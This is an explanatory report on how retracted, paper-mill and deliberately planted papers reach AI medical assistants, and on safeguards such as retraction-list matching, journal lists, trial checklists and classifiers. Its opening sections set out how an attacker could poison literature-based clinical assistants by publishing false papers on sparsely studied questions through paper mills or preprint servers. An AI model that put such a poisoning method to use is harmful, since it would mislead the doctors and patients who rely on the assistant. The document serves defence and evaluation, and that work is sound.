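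Accidental contamination may understate the danger of planting false papers on purpose, because most retracted papers answer questions that few patients ask. An attacker could choose a question that people do ask and that has little published research, then write the false claim plainly enough for a model to repeat easily. Paper mills already deceive editors without trying to do any of this.

Accidental contamination might also overstate what an attacker could do. Many businesses have produced mill papers over two decades, and an individual could not match their volume. The retracted papers that assistants repeat most readily include trials by well-known scientists in leading journals, which other researchers cited for years before anyone found the problem. A new paper by unknown authors would lack that reputation and citation history.

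Whether the second effect outweighs the first probably depends on the subject. A planted paper would usually have less influence than the famous retracted ones on a question with hundreds of sound trials, but it could matter a great deal on a question with only five papers. Rates of accidental contamination averaged over all of medicine would understate the risk for such sparsely studied questions.

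A direct test would follow a false paper from journal submission to an AI assistant's answer, on a subject with real competing evidence. Researchers have good reason not to run this test, because the paper could mislead patients. Osmanovic Thunström's team consulted doctors and patients and chose a trivial disease with an absurd name, yet a false claim still reached a medical journal. Researchers could more safely add a false paper to a private copy of a large database and test whether an assistant retrieves it and uses it in an answer, though this would not test whether a journal would accept the paper.

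### Cost, delay and who would bother

The most practical objection is that publishing false papers is a poor method of attack. A journal may take months to review a manuscript and may charge a large fee. Submission also requires names, institutions and contact details, which investigators could trace. Someone who wanted to spread a health rumour could post it on social media the same day.

Paper mills weaken this objection because they already sell most of what an attacker would need. Businesses such as ARDA guarantee publication, and others sell places on author lists. An investigator who traced a paper planted this way might find only a paper mill's customer, or a scientist whose identity someone else had used.

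Preprints make false papers even easier to plant. The server that hosted the bixonimania papers is free to use, and it posted work by invented people from an invented university within days. It is unknown whether stricter servers would have accepted the same manuscripts.

This reply has limits, though, because mill customers mostly want a publication for their careers and care little about what it claims. A buyer who wanted a particular false statement about a particular drug would be asking for a different product, and these researchers describe no case of a mill selling one. Mills also stay in business by avoiding attention, so they might not want a customer whose paper was meant to have an effect. ARDA could also offer almost no journals that MEDLINE covers.

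A false claim that favours one company's product also points towards that company, even if the listed authors are untraceable. This risk of exposure would deter an established drug manufacturer more than a clinic that can close and reopen under another name, or somebody who only wanted to cause confusion.

Anyone trying to influence a chatbot that searches the open web has little need for a paper, since the stem-cell clinics influenced such chatbots with ordinary web pages. Publishing a paper makes more sense against an assistant that relies mainly on the medical literature, because a web page would never enter its collection. Such assistants include the ones doctors use to make decisions about patients, so publishing a paper, though slower and more expensive, reaches the users whose mistakes could do the most harm.

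## Which safeguards work, and what do they miss?

Checking each paper against a list of retractions is easy and rarely wrong, and it would catch most of the retracted papers that assistants have repeated in tests. It cannot catch a paper-mill article that no journal has retracted, or a false paper that somebody planted recently. Journal lists, trial checks and automatic classifiers can catch some of those, but they also flag sound papers, and where bad papers are rare, most of a classifier's flags are wrong.

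### Matching papers against retraction lists

Nearly every recent paper has a DOI, and papers in PubMed also have a PubMed ID. The Retraction Watch file lists both where they exist, so a program can run the check by marking every document in the retrieval corpus whose DOI or PubMed ID appears in the file.

Programs that use the Retraction Watch file can mislabel papers if they misread its fields. According to Crossref's documentation, *Retraction Watch*, one column records whether a notice is a retraction, a correction, an expression of concern or a reinstatement. A program that ignores this column will mark corrected papers as retracted. *Retractions data update* (Portenoy, 2024) reports that OpenAlex made this mistake with about 2,300 works that had received only corrections or expressions of concern, and that it has fixed the labels. The file may also show a missing PubMed ID as 0, so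 a program that treats 0 as a real ID could match a sound paper without an ID to a retracted paper without one.

Crossref's programming interface (API) combines the retractions that publishers register with those that Retraction Watch collects, and it may list the same retraction once from each source. In an example record published by Crossref, the two entries for one retraction give different DOIs, one for the article and one for the retraction notice. This may be a typing error, but a program that used both entries would mark the notice as a retracted paper. Crossref's *Ticket of the month* (2024) reports that each source contains retractions that the other lacks, so a developer needs both.

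Matching by DOI is very accurate. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026, *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*) matched Retraction Watch data to OpenCitations, an open citation database, and compared titles in a random sample of 300 matches. The titles agreed in all 292 cases where OpenCitations listed a title.

Relying on a single list is a bigger risk. PubMed flagged as retracted 88.8% of the Retraction Watch papers that had a PubMed ID, so an assistant that checked only PubMed would have missed about one in nine. Timing may explain some of this gap, because the Retraction Watch copy dated from 30 October 2026 and the PubMed data came from an annual release.

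Retraction Watch updates its file every working day. From May to mid-November 2026, it added roughly 30 retractions per working day across all fields. An assistant that refreshed its copy once a month could be missing some 600 retractions by the end of the month, and one that refreshed yearly could miss more than 7,000. The download is free, so there is little reason not to refresh daily. Crossref advises anyone who needs to know when an entry appeared to collect the changes each day. This record would also let a developer show which retractions were listed when an assistant gave a particular answer.

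The assistant can also check the few papers it is about to cite for retractions just before it displays the answer. Bakker and colleagues recommend the same precaution for systematic reviews, because journals may retract a study while a review is in preparation. In 2025, Tay told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines did not check retraction data in real time.

Even perfect matching fails if nobody has recorded the retraction. Ivan Oransky told the magazine that the Retraction Watch Database is not comprehensive, because accurate entries require manual work. The journal also has to retract the paper first. Bakker and colleagues cite an average of nearly 33 months between publication and retraction, so an assistant that checked for retractions every day could still present a typical retracted paper as sound for that long.

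### Uploaded PDFs

An uploaded file never passes through the developer's corpus, so it needs its own check. Tay recommends that the software extract the DOI from the PDF, look it up and warn the user about any retraction, even if the PDF itself isn't marked as retracted. Many PDFs have a "Check for updates" button that shows the paper's current status, but Tay says most readers never click it.

The software has to extract the paper's own DOI, not one from the reference list. Old scans may have no DOI, and a preprint has a different one from the published article. The software could instead match by title and year, as Gracia did, but short or duplicated titles could produce false matches. If only the title matches, the assistant could show the user the retraction notice and ask whether it concerns the same paper.

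### Excluding retracted papers or showing a warning

Once the software has identified a retracted paper, the developer can remove it from the search results or keep it with a warning. Clarivate's *Retraction awareness* states that its Web of Science Research Assistant excludes retracted papers from its answers. Tay found that Scopus AI also leaves them out, and recommends excluding them by default.

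Removal is simple and hard to get wrong. A model cannot summarise a paper it never receives, or leave out a warning about it, as the scite assistant did. Yuanxi Fu, an information scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told MIT Technology Review that retraction is a very important quality indicator in a tool for the general public, because people outside science need to know that a paper no longer counts.

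The case for a warning is strongest when someone asks about a particular study. A patient who has read about a retracted trial needs to learn that the journal retracted it. If the developer has removed both the trial and its retraction notice, the assistant may find nothing or rely on the model's memory, which Thelwall found seldom reveals a retraction. EBSCO, which sells databases to libraries, adds that retracted work can help readers understand how a scientific debate developed and what went wrong.

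Removal also hides errors in the retraction data. A tool that dropped every paper OpenAlex flagged as retracted in early 2024 would have lost some that journals had only corrected, and its users would not have known. If the tool had kept those papers and shown a warning and a link, users could have found the mistake.

These arguments fit different kinds of question, so a developer can use a different policy for each. An assistant can exclude retracted papers when answering a general question about a treatment, but show a retracted paper with its retraction notice if the user names or uploads it. Tay suggests an optional mode that gives the notice to the model and marks the paper as retracted wherever the answer cites it. Ordinary code would add the mark, so it would appear even if the model didn't mention the retraction.

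An assistant should show a warning on a paper with an expression of concern rather than remove it, because the journal may still clear the paper. Crossref cautions that its data are less complete for expressions of concern than for retractions, so users can infer very little from the absence of a warning.

Readers can also install a browser extension that flags retractions. When MSK Library looked up its retracted breast cancer paper with one of these, LibKey Nomad, the warning appeared in the search results.

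### Carrying the warning into the prompt

If the developer keeps retracted papers, each passage from them has to reach the model with a retraction warning. When the software splits up a paper, it can attach the retraction status, and ideally the reason, to every passage.

Gracia's October 2026 test on EU law gives some evidence that models would use such a label. When passages had dates and labels, the five models chose the corrected version over the original 93% of the time, compared with 53% without them. One correction in the study changes the minimum time for keeping certain records from one year to two, and the wording alone doesn't show which is right.

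The labels also helped when a model had earlier given the wrong version from memory, increasing how often it chose the corrected text from 48% to 91%. This is encouraging for medicine, where a model may have learned a retracted finding in training.

The result may not transfer to doctors' questions. Gracia's prompt asked outright which version was correct, whereas a doctor asks whether a drug works, so the model has to apply the label without being prompted. The tools failed to do this in Tay's test of a stamped PDF.

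A retraction provides no corrected version, so the model has to rely on other papers or report that the evidence is missing. It may also have to work out whether the retraction casts doubt on the results, since a paper retracted for plagiarism may have sound results. A medical prompt may contain passages from 30 papers, including reviews that repeat the retracted finding but carry no warning about it.

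Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether a retraction label changes an assistant's answers. They could mix passages from a retracted trial with sound ones, ask ordinary clinical questions with and without the label, and count how many answers changed.

### Reader comments and journal lists

An assistant needs other evidence about papers that no journal has retracted. Oransky and other experts told MIT Technology Review that models should receive more context, such as journals' peer reviews and critiques from PubPeer. This could help considerably with papers that readers have reported but journals have not retracted. But PubPeer critiques can be mistaken, so an assistant should present them as unresolved criticism.

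Lists are the usual safeguard against predatory journals. *Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026) describes free software that checks many lists at once. They include the Directory of Open Access Journals, which has more than 22,000 journals it considers legitimate, and an archive of Beall's list, which has about 2,900 predatory publishers and journals. Others come from Algeria's higher education ministry and from an organisation that tracks hijacked journals, which are real journals whose websites somebody has copied.

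If a journal is on one of these lists, the software reports the list's classification with high confidence. Otherwise it checks OpenAlex and Crossref data for warning signs, such as more than 1,000 papers a year, fewer than 0.5 citations per paper, or missing abstracts and reference lists. It returns "unknown" when there is too little evidence. It also shows what each source contributed and where the sources disagree. For *Nature*, it returned "legitimate" with a confidence of 0.86.

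Some of the warning signs are weak, because large, reputable journals also publish more than 1,000 papers a year and a sound journal in a local language may attract few citations. Florath expects more "unknown" results for legitimate journals from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe, because the lists cover those regions poorly. An assistant that excluded every "unknown" journal would lose good research about people in those regions.

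Florath's article includes no tests of the software's accuracy and leaves them to later work. The software has a more basic limit because it assesses journals rather than individual papers. It would pass most paper-mill articles in Springer Nature, Elsevier or Wiley journals and fail a properly run trial in a predatory journal. Journal status is therefore more useful shown beside a citation than used as a filter.

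### Checks on individual trials

Researchers who write systematic reviews have developed checks for individual trials. TRACT (Trustworthiness in Randomised Controlled Trials) is a checklist that covers a trial's governance, authors and timing, how many patients dropped out, and whether the patients' starting characteristics and the results are plausible. INSPECT-SR helps reviewers decide whether they can trust a trial enough to include it. It covers any notices published about the trial and the trial's conduct, governance, text, figures and results.

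A reviewer using such a check might notice that one hospital supposedly recruited 400 patients with a rare disease in three months without losing contact with any of them. That could expose an invented trial years before a journal acts. These checks also cover the studies that matter most for treatment decisions.

The checks take time and judgement, and they need information from outside the paper, such as the trial's registration. An assistant could not easily complete them for 30 papers while a user waits. A developer could have experts check the main trials of common treatments in advance, or prefer reviews whose authors applied the checks. The checks do not cover laboratory studies, where mill papers are especially common. An honest trial can also fail them because it is poorly reported, and a careful forger can register a trial and invent a believable number of dropouts.

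Handing the job to a general-purpose model is risky, since the models that Thelwall tested reported clear errors in most papers.

### Classifiers and the clinicians' objections

Automatic classifiers are fast enough to score every paper in a corpus. Scancar and colleagues built one that looks for the style of paper mills in cancer research. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether a biomedical paper has been retracted and to explain its prediction. The model uses the title, the abstract and information about the authors, institutions and journal.

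The researchers collected 12,192 PubMed articles and trained the model on 10,000 of them. They tested it on 500 papers about various diseases and about 1,200 on four cancers that they had kept out of the training set. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of retracted papers that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

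The average over the five test sets was 76.2%, compared with 66.9% for the best of the other models. This average is not the percentage of predictions that were right.

Much of the performance comes from reputation. The average score fell to 66.5% without the added data on citation records and journal rankings. The researchers also compared predictions for papers on similar subjects whose authors, institutions or journals had different reputations. They detected bias involving low-ranked journals in 46% of 2,192 papers, and none involving high-ranked journals. Their most effective remedy removed over 80% of all detected bias cases but cut the F1 score to 49.9%. A milder remedy, in which models generated arguments for and against each paper, removed about 30% and kept the score at 73.5%.

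A classifier that treats a journal's prestige as evidence that a paper is genuine will tend to miss paper-mill articles in prestigious journals. It will also most often wrongly flag papers from new researchers and small institutions.

Three clinicians reviewed a sample of the outputs and sharply criticised the arguing version in their published comments. In one comment, the reviewer objected to labelling a paper fraudulent without evidence of fraud when the abstract was merely poor, and warned that this confusion could lead to legal proceedings. The reviewer also called it unfair to discredit authors for having few citations, because "Everyone has to start somewhere." Another comment described the verdict on a Japanese laboratory study as a false positive and the attack on the scientist's credibility as libellous. A third complaint was that the output provided no insight into the quality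 of the science.

This may be partly because of how the model learned to write explanations. A larger model wrote the training examples after being told which papers journals had retracted and instructed to make a firm case against them. The smaller model therefore learned to argue for a conclusion, which it can do without finding a real fault. Chen and colleagues advise against using the predictions to accuse anyone of misconduct or to reject manuscripts automatically. Similar objections would apply to silently removing papers from an assistant's corpus.

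### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a better classifier flags 90% of bad papers and passes 95% of sound ones. The table shows what it would do in a corpus of 100,000 papers.

| Share of papers that are bad | Bad papers flagged | Bad papers missed | Sound papers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 180 | 20 | 4,990 | 3.5% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 300 | 4,850 | 36% |
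| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

In the top row, only 200 papers are bad, and the classifier finds 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,800 sound papers, which is 4,990. A developer who deleted every flagged paper would remove about 28 sound papers for each bad one. In the bottom row, deleting every flagged paper would remove two bad papers for each sound one.

Chen and colleagues tested their model on sets of papers in which 22% to 39% were retracted. Its F1 score on the general test set was 68.6%. If precision and recall were both 68.6%, the model would wrongly flag about 9% of sound papers. In a corpus where 0.2% of papers are retracted, only about 1.5% of its flags would then be correct.

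Requiring two classifiers to flag a paper would help if their errors were unrelated. If each had the error rates used in the table, about 39% of the papers they both flagged would be bad, even at a prevalence of 0.2%. But two classifiers that count an obscure journal as a warning sign will often flag the same sound papers, so the real gain would be smaller.

Mohasel Arjomandi found the same problem in real data. Some screening tools flag papers that cite retracted work, and the study tested how well this predicts retraction. It ranked 10.5 million biomedical papers using the retractions known at the end of January 2024. Journals retracted 4,323 of those papers (0.041%) over the next 33 months.

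Citing retracted work was associated with later retraction. Journals retracted 0.035% of the papers that cited no retracted work and 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper. Within the same journal and year, the odds of retraction were about three times as high for papers that cited retracted work. Yet journals later retracted only nine of the 1,000 top-ranked papers. Removing reviews, which often cite retracted papers but are seldom retracted, raised the number to 22. This signal also missed 84% of the later retractions, because those papers cited no retracted work.

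Some of the flagged papers that have not been retracted are probably unreliable too, since journals never retract most paper-mill papers. The low success rate therefore measures how well the flag predicts retraction, and it understates how many flagged papers are unreliable.

The best signal of a future retraction can also change quickly. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting point to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, the journal's past retraction rate worked much better. Journals later retracted 6.8% of the 1,000 papers ranked highest by that rate, compared with 1.1% of those ranked highest by citations of retracted work. When the starting point was four months later, the top 1,000 by journal rate included only one future retraction.

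These results support using classifiers selectively. A flag should carry more weight in fields where mill papers are common, such as research on single genes in cancer. Even there, lowering a paper's rank or sending it to a human reviewer is safer than deleting it.

### Checking what a review relied on

Detecting indirect contamination requires checking the papers that a review cites. LibKey, a Third Iron service that links library users to articles, already flags papers that cite retracted articles. Third Iron's *About Article Retractions* cautions that such a flag does not necessarily mean anything is wrong with the paper.

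A flag on papers that cite retracted work would appear often. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, 2.1% of papers cited at least one already retracted paper. If an assistant chose 33 of these papers at random for an answer, the chance of at least one flag would be about 50%. Users who saw a warning on half of their answers would soon learn to ignore it.

Warnings would be more useful if they appeared only when a review had pooled a retracted trial. Bakker and colleagues point to Epistemonikos, a database of health evidence that distinguishes the studies a review included from those it merely cited. An assistant with such data could give far fewer and better warnings, but someone would still have to redo the review's calculation without the trial to see whether the conclusion changes.

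Authors can avoid citing some retracted papers in the first place, because Clarivate's EndNote, a reference manager, warns them when they insert one into a manuscript. Correcting published reviews is much harder. Bakker and colleagues describe a study in which researchers notified systematic review authors about retracted trials they had cited. A year later, 89% of the reviews remained uncorrected.

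### A score for handling retractions

Developers also need to know whether their safeguards work. The retraction-aware score from *Dead Science Walking* is one way to measure this:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim)

Neither part counts citations that only describe the history of a subject. The "max" sets the denominator to 1 if an answer has no supporting citations, which avoids dividing by zero.

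Suppose an answer has ten supporting citations, two of them to retracted trials, and includes a warning about one of those two. The score is 1 − 1/10, or 0.90. It would be 0.80 with no warnings and 1 with warnings about both.

The score is easy to calculate from public data but also easy to raise without improving the answer. Adding ten sound supporting citations would lift it from 0.90 to 0.95 while the unlabelled retracted trial stayed in place. An answer with no citations scores 1, even if the model repeats a retracted finding from memory. The score also gives a retracted trial the same weight whether it decides the whole answer or supports a minor detail.

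*Dead Science Walking* says a system that cites papers broadly from PubMed might score about 0.998. A system with no safeguards would get the same score if two in a thousand of its citations were to retracted papers. The score is most informative on fraud-prone subjects, but even there it does not account for undetected paper-mill papers or reviews that relied on retracted trials.

### What the companies say

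Most public statements from AI search companies date from a 2025 MIT Technology Review article, so their products may have changed since. By then, Consensus had begun combining retraction data from several sources. Elicit relied on OpenAlex's flags and was "still working on aggregating sources of retractions", while the Allen Institute for AI did not check for retractions automatically. Perplexity said only that it did not claim to be 100% accurate, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions about its results.

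These statements and Clarivate's all address retracted papers. None describes a check for paper-mill articles or for reviews that relied on retracted trials. They also omit details a hospital would need, such as how often each company refreshes its data and whether it checks uploaded files.

*Dead Science Walking* suggests a standard disclosure form that would list a system's sources, its retraction filtering, the date of its latest literature and whether AI-written reports can enter the corpus. The proposal concerns AI systems that help write scientific papers, but hospitals could ask the makers of medical assistants for the same information.

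### Which papers each safeguard reaches

Newly planted papers are the hardest to catch. They are not on any retraction list, and whoever plants them can choose a reputable journal and avoid the templates that classifiers recognise. Excluding preprints would have kept out the two papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, but not the journal article that cited it.

| Safeguard | Retracted papers | Mill papers not yet retracted | Articles in predatory journals | Reviews that used retracted trials | Newly planted papers |
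|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching identifiers, then excluding or warning | Most | No | Only retracted ones | Only retracted ones | No |
| PubPeer comments | Some | Those that readers have reported | A few | A few | Only after somebody notices |
| Journal lists | Few | Only those in listed journals | Many | Few | Only those in listed journals |
| TRACT and INSPECT-SR | Some trials | Some trials | Some trials | Only by checking the pooled trials | Some trials |
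| Classifiers | Some | Some, with many false alarms | Some, with a bias against low-ranked journals | Few | Those that resemble known bad papers |
| Checking references for retractions | Some | Some | Some | Many, with many false alarms | Few |
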